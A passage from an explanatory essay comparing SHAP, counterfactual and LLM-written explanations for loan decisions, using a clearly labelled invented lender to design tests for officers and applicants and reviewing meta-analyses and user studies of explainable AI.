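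But many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that more work experience would have got him an interview, and not mention the test. Software that looks for helpful advice may unintentionally leave out the grounds for contesting a decision, because it searches for things people can change, such as their savings. Those grounds are often race, sex or age, which people can't easily change. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected both to give people useful advice and to help them contest a decision.

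Checking for every improper reason is hard because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are seven combinations to check for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Checking them all could still miss discrimination. If a model uses postcodes and has no record of race, changing an applicant's race can't change the prediction, even if the postcodes act as a proxy for race.

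Another ground for objecting is that the model's general pattern doesn't fit the person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would be lower if he weren't vegan. This makes sense for most people, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron in the body. The counterfactual gives him grounds to object only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

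The remaining ground is an error, such as a wrong debt-to-income ratio in a mortgage application. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert the applicant to the error, and they could work out the correct figure, but a counterfactual about savings wouldn't help them find it. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could more simply ask applicants to confirm its records. This is a good argument against relying on either of the lender's explainers to uncover errors, and the lender can test it.

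### Repeated questions and case workers

Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful by letting people choose their own and test several on the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. This would make it harder for an institution to pick only the explanations that suit it. But someone who asked enough questions might be able to reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information, so the institution would have to limit the number of questions.

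People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised that it mattered for the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law, the field and some statistics. The case workers would draw out relevant facts, as a doctor does when asking about a patient's headaches, and help choose the questions.

The proposal is sensible but untested, and Huang and Grote leave open how much it would be worth spending on it. They also assume fully automated decisions, whereas at the invented lender a case worker would also have to find out what the officer did with the prediction. It would probably be better if someone other than the lender employed the case workers, since they would be helping people challenge the lender.

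### The lender's test with invented applicants

The lender recruits people who have applied for credit in the past few years and gives them letters addressed to invented applicants. Each letter comes with a few pages about that applicant's life and finances, because a real applicant would already know these things. Participants also get a leaflet on the reasons the lender is not allowed to use. They aren't trained to read SHAP charts or counterfactuals, because real applicants wouldn't be either.

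The lender prepares 24 files, all ending in a refusal. Twelve refusals are sound. Six rest on a wrong record: three files list a repaid loan as open, and three contain a mistyped salary. For the other six, the lender builds a faulty version of its model that breaks the lender's rules by adding ten points to the predicted risk of anyone who has taken parental leave.

One of these six applicants has a high income, low debt and a period of parental leave. This applicant's predicted risk should be 0.2, but the faulty model gives 0.3, which is above the lender's limit of 0.25. The SHAP chart compares this applicant with approved applicants, all of whom have low debt and no parental leave.

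| Letter (invented case) | What it contains besides the refusal |
|---|---|
| Bare notice | "Your predicted risk is above our limit." |
| SHAP | One bar: parental leave adds 10 points |
| Counterfactual, any feature | "Without parental leave, your predicted risk would have been 20% instead of 30%." |
| Counterfactual, changeable features only | "We found no change you could make that would have altered the decision." |

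In this case SHAP shows the improper reason, but a counterfactual explainer designed for recourse leaves it out. The lender can discover this without participants. It should test the version it intends to send, and if the explainer can't include forbidden reasons, fix that before asking anyone to read the letters.

The test has four groups. The first gets the bare notice, the second gets SHAP, and the third gets the counterfactual explainer. The fourth gets the bare notice with a copy of the applicant's records, as Huang and Grote's argument suggests. If the fourth group finds more wrong records than any other group, the lender should send applicants their records whichever explainer it chooses.

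Each participant reads four letters in random order, two with sound refusals, one with a wrong record and one with an improper reason. For each letter, they say whether they would contest the refusal and on what ground, or what they would change before applying again. They answer in their own words, because a list of possible grounds would give the answers away. Two people who don't know which letter a participant saw mark the answers.

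| Refusal (invented case) | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Contest it and name the record | Share contested on the right ground |
| Improper reason | Contest it and name the reason | Share contested on the right ground |
| Sound | Don't contest it, and name a change within the applicant's means | Share contested needlessly, and share of planned changes that work when the lender reruns the model |

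The lender has to report these scores separately. Someone who contests everything would challenge every wrong decision, but might rarely give the right ground and would waste time contesting sound refusals. Someone who always plans to pay off debt would often score well on recourse but never notice an error.

Results should also be reported separately for the two kinds of wrong record, because a sentence about debt can point to a repaid loan but not to a mistyped salary. A test with mostly repaid loans would therefore favour the counterfactual explainer, so the lender should weight the results by how often each error occurs in its real files.

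Correcting an error does not always change the outcome. Suppose a clerk recorded a low income for an applicant who has a high income and high debt. Correcting the income would lower the predicted risk from 0.8 to 0.3, which is still above the limit. A participant who names the income as the error should still be marked right, since the record is wrong and could affect another decision. The lender could also ask these participants what they would do if the refusal stood after the correction, and check whether that would reverse the refusal.

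The lender wants to detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong decisions that people contest on the right ground. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, this takes about 170 answers about wrong decisions in each group. Each participant gives two such answers, so if the correlation between them is 0.2, the lender needs about 102 people per group (170 × 1.2 / 2), or 408 in all. It should also report the results for first letters separately, because by the fourth letter a participant has had more practice than almost any real applicant. Those results will be much less certain because they use only a quarter of the answers.

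### Accessible explanations

Some applicants can't see a SHAP chart. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies in which users evaluated explanations, 33 of them involving SHAP. Only one study included people who reported a visual impairment.

They then asked people with sight loss to try SHAP and LIME explanations of traffic predictions in an online session. Ten people signed up, four came, and one left because of technical problems. The remaining three, two of whom were blind, agreed that simplified explanations gave them a better overall understanding than detailed ones. One had trouble with the detailed SHAP chart even with a written description. Tables were hard to picture, even when the software read out the row headings. Participants preferred paragraphs or simple lists.

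Three people judging explanations on behalf of a fictional traffic manager can't show which explainer blind applicants would use more successfully. But the study reveals a problem with the lender's test. If the SHAP letter is just a chart that screen readers can't interpret, a blind participant effectively gets the bare notice. The lender should add the same information in words, such as "Compared with approved applicants, your debt adds 40 points to your predicted risk and your income adds 20."

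The lender should also offer large print and audio, and ask people who read with difficulty to try the letters before the main test. Each group may have too few disabled participants for a separate statistical comparison, so the lender could interview some of them while they work through the letters. It could also pay for extra sessions in case the technical problems recur.

### Consent and distress

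With invented applicants, the lender doesn't have to deceive anyone into believing they have been refused a loan. The letters may still upset participants who are in debt or have recently had an application rejected. Before participants agree to take part, the lender should tell them what the letters are about and that some of the decisions may be wrong. They should be able to stop at any time without losing their payment, and the lender should give everyone details of a free debt adviser. Peixoto and colleagues read their consent form aloud, which could also help people who find long documents difficult.

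People who read about an invented applicant have less at stake than someone who needs the money, and may not know the applicant's finances as well as their own. If the results are promising, the lender could send different letters to real applicants, as long as every version meets the legal requirements. Someone independent should ask the applicants for permission to use their answers and make clear that refusing won't affect any application. The lender could then compare how many recipients of each version successfully contest the decision, correct a record or later get a loan.

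The study would also have to recheck a random sample of refused files to find the errors that applicants miss. When the recheck finds an error, the lender should correct it and reconsider the application immediately, even if waiting to see whether the applicant notices would be useful for the study.

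## What comparisons with SHAP have found and how to read a mixed result

The lender's tests of both explainers on officers and applicants may produce conflicting results, as published studies of explanations have. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, can show how much explanations help on average and how much the results vary.

### The pooled evidence

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong, and compared how often they were right. The effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would mean people with explanations scored one standard deviation higher on average.

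| AI output with explanations, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI output alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Only the comparison with AI output alone shows what the explanations add. Suppose the officers' accuracy scores in the invented case have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 would then be about six points, and one of 0.09 about one point. The lender wants a gain of at least five points, an effect of about 0.42, before it replaces SHAP.

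Even the one-point gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The effect over AI output alone was 0.05 in the 17 studies with a low risk, 0.11 in the 12 with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag rated studies as low-risk if their only flaw was the lack of a published analysis plan, so some of the low-risk results may be too high as well.

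The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Compared with AI output alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the type doesn't systematically affect performance, but the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. In the invented case, that would range from a three-point loss to a 2.5-point gain. These figures give the lender no reason to prefer either explainer.

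The average seems to hide a few exceptions. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average barely changed, at 0.10, but the share of variation that chance couldn't explain fell from 50% to 15%. The analysis left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, and studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did. It therefore provides little evidence about data scientists, and none about applicants who want to contest a decision.

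In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, the combination did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (−0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

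Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without. Whether the person or the AI did better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. The lender's officers may be in this position when a record is wrong, because they can read a payslip and the model can't.

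*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger analysis by the same researchers, seems to support giving explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But those gains include whatever the AI's answer contributed, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory because they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the result may not apply to a lender's risk score.

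### SHAP against LIME and counterfactuals

Direct comparisons can show more about particular explainers, but most are small. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues gave SHAP charts to 22 people and LIME charts to 24, all with experience in data science or machine learning. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five features. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about house prices.

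Participants first answered questions about how the features affected predictions. They then predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. Finally, they answered the same questions about those homes, this time with explanations of counterfactual and misclassified examples.

| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Average comprehension score | 13.73 | 11.42 |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | 15 of 44 | 20 of 48 |
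| Correct predictions with the extra examples | 23 of 44 | 31 of 48 |

The comprehension scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.12). Without the extra examples, both groups predicted the model's output about as well as they would have by guessing. Both improved with the examples, and Jalali and colleagues recommend that explanations include counterfactuals. But no group answered the questions twice without new examples, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. The study also can't show whether counterfactuals are better than SHAP, because the researchers added them to both explainers.

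SHAP users' average comprehension score fell from 8.18 for one home to 5.55 for another that the model was less sure about, while LIME users' scores didn't change significantly. The lender should include plenty of applications close to its limit in the test, because officers probably need the most help with those. Some participants also misread SHAP charts because the software stretched the bars to fill the space, which made small contributions look large. The lender can avoid this by using the same scale on every chart.

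Professionals may want both SHAP and counterfactuals. Cardiovascular healthcare workers in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* preferred SHAP's bar charts as the default because they could read them quickly. Many saw value in counterfactuals for questionable or high-stakes predictions but found them too slow for routine use. The lender could likewise show SHAP first and the counterfactual on request, but it would need to test whether officers ask for the counterfactual when they need it. These findings are based on opinions. Only one loan experiment described earlier seemed to show counterfactuals improving decisions more than LIME, and its figures were inconsistent.

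In finance, the design of an explanation may matter as much as its type. In *Designing effective explainable AI*, Maathuis and colleagues (2026) showed three loan underwriters and three insurance consultants up to five designs for each of four types of explanation. The table gives the underwriters' average usefulness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Type of explanation | Least useful design | Most useful design | Average |
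|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Counterfactual | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Similar and contrasting cases | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Rules | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The averages for feature importance and counterfactuals are only 0.2 apart, but the best and worst designs of each differ by more than a point. A developer could therefore make either type score higher by choosing which designs to compare. Because there were only three raters, even the lead for rules could be due to chance. In a separate workshop, two consultants, a compliance officer and a developer often favoured more complete and technical designs than the underwriters and insurance consultants did. A lender that asks only its compliance staff might therefore choose a chart that its officers find too detailed. Nobody in either group made a decision with the designs, so the ratings can't show which would help an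 officer find a wrong record.

### SHAP values rewritten as prose

Language models can now turn SHAP values into a few sentences of prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which general users found such prose more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The prose also tended to greatly improve their measured understanding of the model's reasoning, but it didn't change how often they agreed with the AI. It could still have helped their decisions, because people who understand a model better might agree with it more when it is right and less when it is wrong, without changing the overall rate.

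In most evaluations of these texts, no one makes a decision. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares charts with and without a language model's commentary, and measures how well people think they understand the AI and how much they trust it. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used separate language models to plan, write and check different texts about the same SHAP values for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Their system beat all 11 alternatives in preference tests for clinicians and patients, but some simpler systems did better for data scientists.

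The checking step is useful because prose can introduce errors that a chart wouldn't contain. In one example from Musicco and colleagues, a draft explanation for a patient listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a prediction of stroke, although its SHAP value had lowered the predicted risk. A lender that puts SHAP values into sentences should check automatically that each sentence states correctly whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

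Lukassen and colleagues tested whether well-written texts lead to better decisions. They had previously found that texts of this kind scored 4 or more out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. In five experiments, language models acting as judges received electricity forecasts and SHAP values, either with or without the prose. Besides the error-estimation experiment described earlier, they ran these tests:

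| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a forecast is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

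The gains in the first three rows weren't significant, but they could still be real. For predicting changes, the odds ratio was 1.37 (95% interval 0.79 to 2.37), so a useful improvement is still possible.

The fall from 30% to 15% is the most important result. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, for example by making use in winter weeks look unusually low. The texts then explained the resulting forecasts as if nothing was wrong. Similarly, an explanation could attribute a prediction to a low income without indicating that the salary had been mistyped.

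Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the prose reduced the judges' ability to flag unreliable forecasts, but it may instead have made them less willing to flag any forecast. With the prose, the judges also called fewer reliable forecasts unreliable, 1.7% compared with 5% without it. d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, accounts for this willingness. It comes to about 1.12 without the prose and 1.08 with it, almost no change, although both figures are imprecise because there were few false alarms. If the same happened with loan officers, a warning about unusual values might help more than a better text.

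Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the texts and also judged them. Kenny and colleagues found that such models only partly reproduce people's results, so the lender would have to test this on its officers.

### Comparisons in which an explanation helped

Some explanations improve performance, usually when they contain something that people need for the task and can't easily work out. In Chen and colleagues' study, LIME and SHAP each did best on one of the two tasks, the one where its output came closest to giving the answer. In Shymanski and colleagues' pension study, the explanations that beat placebos taught people how to make the decision.

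An explanation also has to take little effort to read compared with its benefit. Haag describes a 2023 experiment by Lukas-Valentin Herm in which explanations of why a model classified a medical image as it did led to better performance and less mental effort than more complicated types of explanation. Other researchers found that counterfactuals can help with tasks in which people explore or learn. But in an investment task, explanations of why the model made a prediction changed which information people paid attention to and sometimes made their decisions worse.

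Haag explains these differences with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. The theory is plausible, but it can explain almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which form was suitable. The lender can use its task statements to make a prediction in advance. A sentence about debt should help officers find more repaid loans, because it points them to the right record, but it shouldn't help them find more mistyped salaries.

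### Reading a mixed result

An explainer often does better than SHAP on one measure and no better on another. The table gives five common patterns.

| Result | What it supports | Likeliest rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ratings, same accuracy | People prefer the explanation and may be more willing to read it | The format is more pleasant, whatever the content | A placebo in the same format, with enough people to detect a useful gain |
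| More confidence, same accuracy | The explanation changes how sure people feel | Any text reassures them | A placebo, with confidence reported separately for right and wrong decisions |
| Better accuracy, lower faithfulness | The explanation helps with this task on these files | Its mistakes happened not to matter in the files tested | Files in which its mistakes would mislead people |
| Gains for novices only | It gives novices something experts already know | Experts had little room to improve | Harder files for experts |
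| Officers helped, applicants not | It works for people who have training and can see the records | Applicants lacked the records, not a better explanation | The same letter with a copy of the records |

"Same accuracy" should mean that the study was precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. If the interval runs from a loss of four points to a gain of eight, the lender doesn't yet know whether accuracy changed.

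Extra confidence is harmless if people feel surer only when they are right. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues didn't report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, but Lukassen and colleagues did for their language-model judges in the error-estimation experiment. Among wrong answers, average confidence rose from 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data to 3.90 with SHAP values, performance figures and prose. If officers responded like this, they would be less likely to ask a colleague about the very files they needed help with.

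A mixed result is hardest to interpret when users are more accurate with an explainer than with SHAP, but the explainer is less faithful to the model. Suppose an explainer mentions debt in every sentence, whatever the model did. It would score poorly on faithfulness, but officers would catch more errors with it if most of the test files listed a repaid loan as still open. The lender could use these sentences to remind officers to check the loan records, but not to tell applicants why they were rejected.

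Gains for novices may come from the prediction instead of the explanation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, clinicians with less expertise found a decision-support tool more helpful even when it gave no explanation (a correlation of −0.48 between expertise and helpfulness). Adding explanations didn't significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding. A comparison therefore needs a group of novices who see only the prediction.

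Jalali and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their more experienced participants did better with SHAP, while the less experienced ones did better with LIME. The experienced LIME users often answered faster, so they may have been careless. Before deciding that an explainer is unsuitable for experts, the lender should check how long they spent on it.

### The lender's decision

When results are mixed, people can choose whichever measure favours the explainer they already wanted. The hypothetical lender therefore writes down its decision rule before either study begins.

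| Decision (invented case) | Condition |
|---|---|
| Replace SHAP on officers' screens | Accuracy on the test files is at least five points higher than with SHAP and with the placebo, and both 95% intervals are above zero. The change must also pay off on real files, where a missed error costs as much as 20 needless checks |
| Replace SHAP in letters | Either the share of wrong decisions contested on the right ground or the share of workable plans rises by at least 15 points, and the interval for the other measure rules out a fall that large |
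| Add the applicant's records to letters | People find at least 15 points more of the wrong records than with the better explainer |

The new explainer has two chances to pass under the rule for letters, so the lender uses stricter 97.5% intervals there. Ratings and faithfulness scores can't overturn the decisions, though both explainers have to pass basic technical checks before the studies start. If a study is too imprecise to settle a question, the lender keeps SHAP and collects more data.

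In the officers' study, 79 officers each judge 25 files in each of four conditions. Half the files contain a wrong record. Half of these errors involve repaid loans, and the rest are mistyped salaries. All the explanations are sentences of similar length.

| Officers' results (invented case) | Prediction only | Placebo | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans found | 43% | 44% | 45% | 84% |
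| Mistyped salaries found | 53% | 54% | 55% | 44% |
| Correct files accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the test files | 69% | 69.5% | 70% | 76% |
| Clarity rating, out of 5 | | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The counterfactual explainer beats SHAP by six points, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 9.5, and beats the placebo by slightly more. It also gets the best ratings. But the whole gain comes from repaid loans. Officers find fewer mistyped salaries with the counterfactual explainer than with SHAP, probably because its sentences about debt draw their attention away from income.

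In the lender's real files, three quarters of the errors are mistyped salaries. With that mix, officers would find 52.5% of errors with SHAP and 54% with the counterfactual explainer. If 4% of files contain an error, officers using the counterfactual explainer would find 0.6 more errors per 1,000 files but make about 19 more needless checks. If missing an error is as bad as making 20 needless checks, the extra errors found justify only 12 more checks, so the lender keeps SHAP on officers' screens.

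The new explainer would probably help at a branch where most errors are repaid loans. But the rule didn't mention branches, and anyone who divides results in enough ways will find a group in which the losing explainer does better. The lender can test the counterfactual sentences at that branch separately, with a new rule.

The applicants' study has 102 people in each group.

| Applicants' results (invented case) | Bare notice | SHAP | Counterfactual | Bare notice with records |
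|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong records contested on the right ground | 8% | 38% | 36% | 66% |
| Improper reasons contested on the right ground | 2% | 42% | 46% | 3% |
| Both kinds of wrong decision together | 5% | 40% | 41% | 34.5% |
| Sound refusals contested needlessly | 20% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
| Planned changes that would work | 30% | 35% | 72% | 33% |

People contest wrong decisions about equally well with both explainers. The difference is one point, with a 97.5% interval from about −11 to 13, which rules out a difference of 15 points in either direction. But far more of the plans people make with the counterfactual explainer would work. That explainer passes the rule for letters, although it failed the one for officers' screens.

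The records pass as well. People who received them found 28 points more of the wrong records than people with SHAP, but they rarely noticed an improper reason, which the records don't show. The lender therefore plans to send both the counterfactual sentence and the records. No group in the study received both, and some applicants might read the sentence about debt and never look at the records. The lender should test the combined letter on another group of participants before sending it to anyone refused a loan.
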